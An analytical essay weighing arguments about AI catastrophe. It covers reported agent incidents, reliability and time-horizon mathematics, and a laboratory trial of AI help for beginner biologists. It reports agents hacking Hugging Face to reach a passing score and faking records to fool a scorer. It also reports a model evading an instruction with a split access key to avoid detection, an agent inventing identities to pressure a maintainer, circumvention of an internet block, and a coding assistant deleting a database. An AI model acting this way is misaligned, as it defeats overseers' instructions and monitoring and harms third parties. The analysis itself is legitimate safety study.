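People arguing about whether the agents "acted on their own" mix up three questions: who is to blame, whether the agents have wishes of their own, and whether they will go against their instructions and pursue a goal nobody intended.

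OpenAI chose the tests, built the sandbox and let the agents keep running, so it is hard to see who else could be to blame for the July incident. But blame doesn't tell us how dangerous the system is. If a chemical plant leaks because its owner skipped maintenance, the owner is at fault and the chemical is still poisonous. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) blames human failures for the incident and says that inadequate safeguards are the real danger. For this to be reassuring, a skeptic has to add that developers will be more careful in future. That prediction is about the fifth premise, whether people will stop a misbehaving AI, and doesn't address what the AI would do if they didn't.

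More has been written about whether the agents wanted anything than about the other two questions. Notes from the Circus argues that every step of the hack can be described as a system optimizing for a score, and that no step "required anyone to want anything". Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* says the 700 agents were neither ambitious nor loyal to one another. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, objects to phrases such as "rogue agency" because they encourage people to imagine a mind. In a New York Times column, published in translation by La Nación as *Dejemos de hablar de la IA como si fuera humana*, the critic Leif Weatherby points out that the supposedly secret message board consisted of models writing text and other models reading it, which is what language models do.

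Even if these writers are all right, Hugging Face's code was still stolen. Whether an AI system wants something would matter for prediction mainly because people who want something tend to pursue it in many situations and by many routes. Researchers can check whether an AI system behaves that way without deciding whether it wants anything.

Whether a system will pursue an unintended goal against instructions is the only one of these questions that bears directly on catastrophe, because it concerns what the system will do. Playtech's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile* describes an especially clear case from May 27. An internal OpenAI model was stuck on a mathematical proof and proposed getting material from another team's work. A researcher told it to drop the idea and solve the problem locally. The model acknowledged the instruction, then returned to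 its plan, using an access key it had split into pieces to avoid automatic detection.

A skeptic can answer that only the means were unauthorized. Mint says the Hugging Face agents were pursuing the goal they had been given. This is partly true, but OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could exploit software flaws, whereas the agents were pursuing a passing score, and on the impossible tasks these goals differed. Wijk and colleagues also describe agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances of a passing score, because the results would help other agents. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do this, although training in collaboration may have encouraged it, and many of these agents had concluded that they had little chance left.

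Breakthrough Journal calls the idea of misalignment incoherent, because people apply the word both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that ignores an instruction not to hack. The definition used here avoids that problem. It counts the first case as misuse, because the model does what its user intended, and the second as misalignment, whether or not the harm is serious.

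### From cheating to mass harm

Cheating on a test is very different from causing mass death. Wijk and colleagues don't list a desire to hurt anyone among the motives for the attack. Most of the faked records they found were meant to fool an automated scorer, and they saw only rare, weak signs of agents trying to deceive people. However, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, for much of the analysis, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

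If rewarding a model for cheating at programming also made it more willing to lie or do damage elsewhere, small incidents would be a warning about larger ones. Researchers at Anthropic believe this happens, and they think it is because the model takes on the identity of a wrongdoer. Weatherby ridicules that explanation for treating computer programs as if they had souls. But researchers can measure whether the bad behavior spreads, and if it does, that would matter whatever the explanation.

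It is also unclear how much harm an agent will accept to finish a task. The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation excluded this question, and other evidence is mixed. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to data, and another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get something). Agents were less restrained in a test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Fortune (2026) reports that in the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the person in charge, who refused. The institute says nobody had specifically prompted this.

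A third kind of evidence would be misbehavior that no longer serves the task. Financiarul describes an OpenAI agent that was supposed to stay off the internet but kept developing a way around the restriction after it had found another way to answer the question, and even after the task was over. One case could be a quirk, but a pattern would weaken the claim that agents overstep only to finish what people asked for. METR wants outside researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, including what "motives" drove them and how training produced those motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

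Those worried about catastrophe reply that an AI can cause harm as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, which is the idea behind the paperclip maximizer. Schneier calls this "genie behavior", and the Hugging Face break-in is a small-scale example. The agents broke in because the company might hold something useful, not because they were hostile to it.

But the reply doesn't show that the side effects would be enormous. Mass death would have to help the agent reach its goal, or the goal would have to be so large that the agent could kill many people by ignoring them. Few ordinary tasks meet either condition. Doomers often reply that people who might switch an AI off are an obstacle to almost any goal. The agents in July showed little sign of protecting themselves from being switched off, since some accepted what one message called "permadeath" for the sake of an experiment. But they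 kept the project going. The agent that started the main message board passed its research to a successor with more time left, so an unwanted project could outlast any one agent.

In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" and perhaps the last. It is clearly a warning about containment, but how relevant it is to mass harm depends on evidence that is still missing.

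Of the three questions, only the one about how agents behave could plausibly change minds about catastrophe, and it probably matters more to the worried side. If agents reliably stayed within their instructions even when nothing forced them to, people who fear misaligned AI would lose much of their case, although the risk of human misuse would remain. Most skeptics' views depend less on the answer. Marcus could grant that agents will pursue unintended ends and still doubt that this leads to extinction, and Pinker could still point to the limits of the physical world.

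Better security would help, but it has to keep up with the models and work wherever someone runs a capable one, and one careless developer could be enough. OpenAI attributed its incidents both to weak security controls and to models that advanced faster than it had expected, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Fixing the rewards may be harder than fixing the sandbox, because developers have to detect cheating before they can stop rewarding it. In another of the June cases that Financiarul describes, a model got around a block on a government website and took 24 years of data on hospital beds. The AI model grading its answers marked some of them correct and did not consistently flag the workaround.

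## Unreliable agents and errors that build up

The second premise of the worried side's case is that an AI system with a harmful aim could carry out a long plan. A common skeptical argument holds that agents' mistakes would build up over hundreds of steps until the plan failed. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made a well-known mathematical version of this argument in 2023. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls reliability the key problem with generative AI. He complains that the most famous measure of progress on long tasks ignores reliability, because it requires success only half the time.

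Reliability here means how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent behaves, which is separate from its average success rate. For example, an agent that fails at the same task every time is perfectly consistent. The distinction matters because retrying may help an agent that fails at random but not one that fails consistently.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a plan has N steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. Suppose also that a mistake on one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake on another, and that a single mistake ruins the plan. The chance that every step goes right is p multiplied by itself N times:

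P(all N steps succeed) = p^N

To find the longest plan the agent can complete with a chosen success rate s, set p^N equal to s and take logarithms:

N = ln(s) / ln(p)

Skeptics argue that an agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a 69-step plan, a 13% chance of finishing a 200-step plan, and about a one in 23,000 chance of finishing a 1,000-step plan. This is correct if their assumptions hold.

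By the same formula, an agent that is 99.9% accurate at each step has an even chance of completing 693 steps without an error, and at 99.99% it has an even chance of completing 6,931. Each tenfold cut in the error rate lets the agent complete plans about ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that a test of single steps would show the move from 99% to 99.9% as almost no progress. Someone who looks only at such tests could conclude that AI has stalled just as it becomes able to do much longer jobs.

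The researchers also tested models on a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. On every turn, the model had to look up a word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of one group fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Part of the reason was that earlier mistakes led to later ones. When the researchers inserted mistakes into a model's record of its earlier answers, it made more mistakes afterwards.

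This contradicts the assumption that steps are independent, and it supports the skeptic. But the effect disappeared in "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The best of these, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. By the formula above, completing five times as many steps means having one-fifth the error rate per step. Both models date from 2025, and the task, adding up numbers from a list, is much simpler than running a complicated project.

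### Time horizons and hazard rates

Real work doesn't come in equal steps, so METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon measures difficulty and doesn't directly measure how long an agent can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A series of short tasks also doesn't count as a long one, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

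Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, connected time horizons to the argument about compounding errors. The hazard rate is the chance, per unit of task length, that a run which has gone well so far fails. If it stays constant, success falls off like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and the time horizon H is the agent's half-life. The chance of completing a task of length t is:

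S(t) = 0.5^(t/H)

Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on a day's work succeeds a quarter of the time on two days' work. The longest task an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third of its time horizon, and the longest it completes 99% of the time is about a seventieth.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's most recent figures, published on November 20. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, mostly software work with answers that a computer can check, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A task that would take a skilled person 160 hours, or four working weeks, is almost six half-lives long, so on Ord's formula the agent succeeds about 1.6% of the time. If the trend continues, the horizon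 will reach about 270 hours in a year, and the agent will succeed at the same task about two-thirds of the time. On these assumptions, the skeptic's argument is strong today but will be fairly weak by the end of 2027.

### What could be wrong with the calculation

Ord himself no longer believes that the hazard rate is constant. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution:

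S(t) = 0.5^((t/H)^k)

When k is 1, this is the constant-hazard formula. When k is below 1, an agent that has already got a long way into a task becomes less likely to fail in the next hour. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and it has hardly changed as models have improved. The change makes a large difference to very long and very short tasks:

| With a 27-hour time horizon today | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
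|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing a 160-hour task now | 1.6% | 13% |
| Chance of completing it in a year, if the trend holds | 67% | 60% |
| Longest task completed 99% of the time now | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

An agent whose hazard falls over time is therefore eight times more likely to complete the four-week (160-hour) task than the simple formula suggests, but much less reliable on short tasks. People show the same pattern more strongly. Their k in METR's data is about 0.37, which would give them a 26% chance of completing the four-week task at the same time horizon.

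Some models fit neither curve well. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes, and with a k of 0.6, about 44. Ord found this puzzling, and he warns that two curves that fit the data about equally well can give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

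It isn't clear why the hazard falls. Agents may get better at noticing and repairing their mistakes, and Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. But Ord pointed out in 2025 that a falling hazard can also appear when researchers average over easy and hard tasks. Agents fail early on the hard tasks, so the runs that last are mostly on easy ones, and the average failure rate drops even if no agent recovers from its mistakes.

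The time horizon is also uncertain. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 1.6% chance of completing the 160-hour task is therefore a rough guide at best. If the 27-hour horizon were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the chance could be anywhere from 0.008% to 17% with a constant hazard, or from 4% to 29% with a falling one.

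The trend is not guaranteed to continue for another year. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months in early 2025, and since then the trend has mostly surprised people by speeding up.

### Success rates on everyday work

The calculation's biggest weakness is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions, don't involve other people and usually have a definite right answer. METR says agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse again when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. In its November update, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

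OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents working on the company's own research completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. If the agents had a 27-hour time horizon and a constant risk of failure per hour of work, they would have completed roughly 93% and 86%. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of a model to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

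Some of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's human testers were skilled but new to each project, and a researcher who knows the project can do the same work much faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher an hour may therefore take METR's testers longer. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this doesn't explain the whole gap. Experts may be up to ten times faster than METR's testers, but Naam calculates that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are 33 times shorter at OpenAI than the benchmark trend suggests, and 41 times shorter at Google. These tasks last about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for vague or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

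These are the best figures skeptics have, because they come from companies with an incentive to advertise what their agents can do. But they don't fit a constant hazard either. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply 21% on the longer ones. OpenAI measured 35%. A curve drawn through the two October figures and extended to 160 hours gives a success rate of about 1%. Two points are a poor basis for such a long extension, but the result suggests that 1.6% is a reasonable estimate of today's agents' success rate on a messy four-week project, even if it is too low for a tidy one.

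### How agents fail

An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether its failures are random or whether it notices them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton studied both questions in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One contains 165 general research tasks, such as finding facts on the web and combining them. The other tests airline customer service, and the team used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors. Each model attempted every task five times, then again with the instructions reworded, with tools that sometimes broke, and with data in unfamiliar formats. Each model also had to rate its own confidence.

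The team turned the results into twelve measures. The one most relevant to compounding errors is outcome consistency, which for each task is:

(2 × success rate − 1)²

The consistency score equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Over 24 months of new releases, success rates rose a great deal, but overall reliability improved only moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on the research tasks. Many models could cope with a broken tool but did worse when someone reworded a request. The models' confidence also came to match their average success more closely, and the newest models broke rules much less often.

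The newest models in the study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they tested each with only one scaffold, the program that supports the agent. Neither benchmark resembles a project that lasts for weeks. The study gives good evidence that rising success rates have not made agents proportionally more consistent, but less evidence about how today's best agents would handle a long plan.

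*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed study of failures, describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

The team, at Villanova University, then examined 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together. The earliest mistake that led to the failure came a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of cases it was a bad decision made with adequate information, and in 26% the agent had made something up. Evidence of the mistake appeared before the run failed in 72% of cases, and in 88% of those the agents didn't act on it. Usually they didn't mention it. In 19 runs an agent acknowledged the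 evidence and carried on, as when a checker noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error.

This is a good description of errors that persist and spread, and it goes against the idea that a long run gives an agent many chances to correct itself. But Wang and colleagues included only failed runs. An agent that caught and fixed its mistake would usually have succeeded and been left out, so the study can't show how often agents recover. An AI model did the classification, and no human has yet checked a sample of it. The runs come from collections published in 2025, when agents were much weaker. Some of the failures weren't the agents' fault. In 45% of one group of 58 runs, the model provider's content filter had crashed the system, and the surrounding software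 usually printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Developers can fix that kind of fault without improving the model.

### Whether unreliability protects anyone

A company that puts an agent in charge of refunds needs it to succeed every time, while someone trying to cause harm may need only one success. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each of five attempts succeeds on all five about 3% of the time and at least once about 97% of the time. The inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues found would therefore be a much bigger problem for an employer than for an attacker who can keep trying.

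The same reasoning applies to the four-week task. If an agent has a 1.6% chance on each attempt and can make 100 independent attempts at no cost, it succeeds at least once about 80% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.016)^100 ≈ 0.80

A failed attempt is rarely free, however. It uses up money and computing time, and it may lead people to shut the agent down. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt ends the whole effort. The overall chance of success, P, is then the chance of succeeding at once plus the chance of failing, surviving and ending up back at the start:

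P = q + (1 − q)(1 − d)P

Solving for P gives:

P = q / (q + (1 − q)d)

| Chance of success per attempt (q) | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 14% | 3% | 1.6% |
| 13% | 60% | 23% | 13% |
| 67% | 95% | 80% | 67% |

These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured d and the values of q come from software tasks, not from attempts to hurt people. But they show that the skeptic's argument is strong when agents are weak, because what happens after a failure then matters much more. Raising d from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the overall chance from 14% to 3% for weak agents, but only from 95% to 80% for agents that succeed two-thirds of the time. Unreliability and vigilance therefore protect people best together.

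In the Hugging Face incident, d was low, since OpenAI resumed testing after it found an intrusion and the agents got out again within days. But the agents were attacking an ordinary company's website, and people would presumably respond more forcefully to a failed attempt at mass killing.

Unreliability can itself cause harm. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database after people had told it not to. An agent that makes mistakes like this could do serious damage in a hospital or a power company without carrying out any long plan. The compounding-error argument doesn't rule out such accidents, although an accident would have to spread very far to become a physical catastrophe. The argument also applies less when a person uses AI to cause harm, because the person can correct the AI's mistakes along the way.

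### Errors that every attempt shares

The 80% figure depends on the attempts being independent, and they probably aren't. METR tested a GPT-5 agent on tasks close to the agent's time horizon. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Going by these results, unlimited retries would raise its success rate on these tasks from about half to at most about two-thirds. METR normally runs each task only six times, so the agent might complete some of the tasks it always failed if it had a hundred attempts, but more attempts won't help with tasks it is unable to do.

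A 1.6% success rate could therefore mean that the agent has a 1.6% chance of completing any four-week task, in which case 100 attempts would help a great deal. It could also mean that the agent always completes 1.6% of such tasks and never completes the rest, in which case retrying a failed task is useless. The truth is probably somewhere between. After a failure, an AI could switch to a different plan, which might involve a task it can do. This helps less if all its plans depend on the same missing skill.

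Hundreds of the July agents wasted days on the same false belief about the scorer, but their shared notes also let later agents start with what earlier ones had learned. Attempts that share information can share mistakes, but they can also improve. The retry formula keeps q fixed, so it doesn't account for that improvement.

### Agents that check one another

Developers can also reduce errors by having a second agent check the first one's work. If an agent gets 1% of steps wrong and an independent checker catches nine out of ten errors, the remaining error rate is 0.1%. The agent then has an even chance of finishing a plan of about 693 steps, up from 69 without the checker. If the checker shares many of the agent's blind spots and catches only half the errors, that length falls to about 138 steps.

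The Villanova results suggest that checkers in older systems were often the weaker kind. Some accepted made-up facts, and others repeated a wrong decision because they started from the same information. Wang and colleagues report an estimate that an independent judge, reading the evidence the other agents had ignored, could have caught the problem in 74% of the failed runs. The estimate came from the AI model that classified the runs, and nobody reran them with such a judge. Sinha and colleagues tried a simpler kind of teamwork, combining several answers from the same model, but it didn't match the gains from using a larger model.

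A checker that isn't a language model avoids many of these shared errors. Marcus, who has long argued for combining language models with more traditional software, thinks much of the recent progress probably came from tools such as programs that run and verify code. If a program crashes, every agent on the team can see it. Such checks are easy to get for software and mathematics, but much harder to get for a plan that depends on how people will react. Every business that uses agents wants better checking, so AI companies have a strong commercial reason to provide it. They are already working on this, and if they succeed, they will remove whatever protection the world gets from poor checking.

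### The argument that an AI gets only one try

Doomers often say that humanity gets only one try at controlling a superintelligence, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. A skeptic can reply that the AI also gets only one try. A failed attempt to kill or overpower people would reveal what it was doing, and people would shut it down and perhaps every similar system too. In the retry formula, this means d is close to 1, so an AI with a 1.6% chance of success stays at about 1.6% no matter how many attempts it plans.

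This is a good argument against an AI that attempts everything at once in public, but it is weaker if the AI can prepare in private and retry whatever fails. Suppose the agent can repeat 150 of the plan's 160 hours of work until it gets them right, and has only one try at the last ten. With a 27-hour horizon and a constant hazard, its chance of getting through those ten hours is about 77%. This is again an illustration, and it is generous because it assumes that the agent can tell when its preparation has succeeded, which the agents in the Villanova study were bad at, and that its rehearsals resemble what actually happens. Code that works in a test may fail on an unfamiliar system, and nobody can rehearse a government's response to an emergency.

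An AI might also wait until its chance of success was high, but it would need a good idea of when it was likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues measured something close to this by checking whether models were more confident on the tasks they got right than on the ones they got wrong. On the customer-service tasks this ability had generally improved, but on the research tasks it hadn't, and in some of the newest models it had become worse. An AI that can't tell a good plan from a bad one would probably act too early, and people would learn of the danger from its failures while it was still weak. Waiting is also risky for the AI, since developers replace their models often and might retrain or retire it before it acted.

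The one-try argument also treats AI as a single opponent, but many companies train many models, and each one could get its own try. If 50 separate systems each had a 1.6% chance of succeeding over the years, and one system's failure didn't affect the others, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 55%. The argument is reassuring only if people recognize a failed attempt as an attempt and then restrain other systems as well as the one that failed. It therefore depends on the fifth premise, whether people would stop the AI in time, as much as on reliability.

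### Whether reliability is a crux

Reliability is central to only some skeptics' doubts. If agents became dependable over months of work, a skeptic such as Newport would lose much of his reason for doubt, because he questions whether language models are capable enough. Pinker and Marcus would lose much less, because their main objections concern other premises. Proof that agents could never complete more than a few days' work unaided would rule out most scenarios in which an AI acts alone. Showing that today's agents can't work that long changes very little, because people such as Coxon and Hubinger are worried about the systems of the next few years.

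An AI can compensate for its unreliability when failures go unnoticed and do little to set it back, when it can divide a plan into short pieces, and when software can check each piece. METR designs its long tasks to be hard to divide, and an actual plan might be easier to split. A skeptic who relies on compounding errors therefore has to identify a part of the plan that is long and hard to divide, and where a mistake would do serious damage to the plan. Physical work and dealing with suspicious people are the obvious candidates.

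Estimates of how long the obstacle will last depend on the evidence used. If METR's trend continues, it will take about nine months for agents to reach a 50% success rate on the 160-hour task. Reaching 99% would take a little over two and a half years if the risk of failure per hour stays constant during a task, and nearly four if it falls. Ord calculated in 2025 that each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take about two years, but at the present pace it takes one. Progress on everyday work is harder to judge. The success rate that OpenAI reports for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, but Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time has grown much more slowly than forecasts predicted. Nobody has good measurements at higher success rates. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one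 would require many more tasks, and even a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

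## Work that has to be done in the physical world

An agent that could carry out a long plan on a computer would still have to get physical work done, which is the third premise of the worried side's case. Talking Points Memo gives the usual objection by asking how a language model would make a deadly pathogen "without human staff support or lab trained humanoid robots". The site considers such arguments a distraction from lesser harms, but several skeptics, including Pinker and Benthall, base much of their case on it. The objection combines four needs that software can meet to very different degrees: manual labor, materials and equipment, tacit knowledge, and elapsed time.

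### What software can and can't replace

Software can reduce the amount of physical work, for instance by simulating an experiment and ruling out a bad idea before anyone tries it. An AI can do the remaining work only through machines or people, so this part of the dispute is about robots and the people an AI might recruit.

The need for materials and equipment is harder to avoid. An agent with money can compare prices, place orders and book machines, and an agent without money might steal it. But an agent can't copy a material the way it copies a file. The owner has to agree to supply the material and send it to someone who will receive it, and some sellers check who is buying.

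Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions don't fully convey. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, because people learn it by watching someone experienced and then failing many times under supervision. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to measure out a liquid properly. Software can describe much of what experts never wrote down and comment on a photograph of an experiment, but the person at the bench still has to practice.

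When Pinker says that some knowledge comes only from observation and experiment, he is referring to the time they take. Faster thinking by an AI doesn't make cells grow or parcels travel any faster. A survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT suggests that these delays already matter. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments, over the past two years, and about 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested ideas. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users, though they are also the people most likely to notice such a change.

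An AI can save time by running many experiments at once or by choosing better ones. Today's agents aren't very good at choosing. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave agents everything the laboratory knew at the time, and asked them to commit to the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The criteria came from what the laboratory actually decided, so an agent could have lost marks for a sensible alternative. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and adding a one-sentence hint revealed that the agents had the knowledge to choose better. They seem to lack judgment more than information, and that may change soon.

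The clearest exception to the skeptic's argument is that people already run some machinery over networks. An agent that took control of it could act in the physical world without recruiting people or building new machines. But the agent could only make the machinery do what it was built to do, and staff can often shut it down or run it manually.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence on tacit knowledge comes from a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. By then, AI models had started to beat experts on written biology tests; OpenAI's o3 had done better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post by one of the trial's senior authors (2026). In the trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether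 such models could help beginners succeed at real laboratory work.

The trial's 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half came from biological fields. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

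The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to pick the right supplies themselves from a list that also included irrelevant items. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The five tasks together modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial's three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The other two tested how well people could measure things.

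Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The difference isn't statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut a beginner's chances by three-quarters or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

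The researchers found no significant difference on any single task in the full group, although people with AI did better on four of the five. The most notable gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favor about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, which was a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

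After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These analyses are less reliable than the main comparison because the researchers chose some of them after seeing how few people had succeeded. Still, they suggest that AI gave a modest amount of help.

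Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who used AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, probably because movements are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

### How far the trial supports skeptics

Skeptics who stress tacit knowledge have good reason to cite this trial. Models that outscored experts on written tests didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, and most experts had expected them to do better. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result. The median forecast was that 12% would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The virologists, who presumably know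 the work best, were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%.

But the trial also offers evidence that tacit knowledge is not a high barrier. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Nine of the 153 beginners completed all three core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher. At that rate, if 20 similar people tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 70%. This estimate applies only to these exercises, and making an actual weapon would be much harder.

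*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later study by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), found that some of the failures came from bad advice rather than poor manual technique. It examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. Before doing any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set, which requires only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those.

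| What happened to the 77 people with AI on the DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces in their last attempt | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Chose correctly but failed at the bench | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people who chose correctly, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose well may also have been better at lab work, but it shows that better advice could have made a real difference. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made.

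The trial's other limits don't all favor the same side. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which participants would have had to obtain themselves in a real attempt. They also simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. On the other hand, eight weeks is a short time to learn laboratory work, and many participants made poor use of the AI. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the models. The most important limit for assessing misaligned AI is that people decided what to do and did all the work by hand. The trial measured whether AI can advise a beginner, but an AI in charge of a project could choose experienced workers instead.

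An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also compared beginners with and without AI. It was based on the premise that a lack of skill, more than a lack of knowledge, is often the main barrier for beginners in biology. It found no significant difference between the groups, but had only about ten participants.

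How high that barrier is depends on which skills the work requires. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), who work at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. By their estimate, learning to carry out a whole procedure on time and recognize common failures takes weeks to months, learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They argue that the easiest forms of misuse need only the basic skills. A skeptic could accept their estimates and still doubt that a project to kill people on a vast scale would run into only familiar problems.

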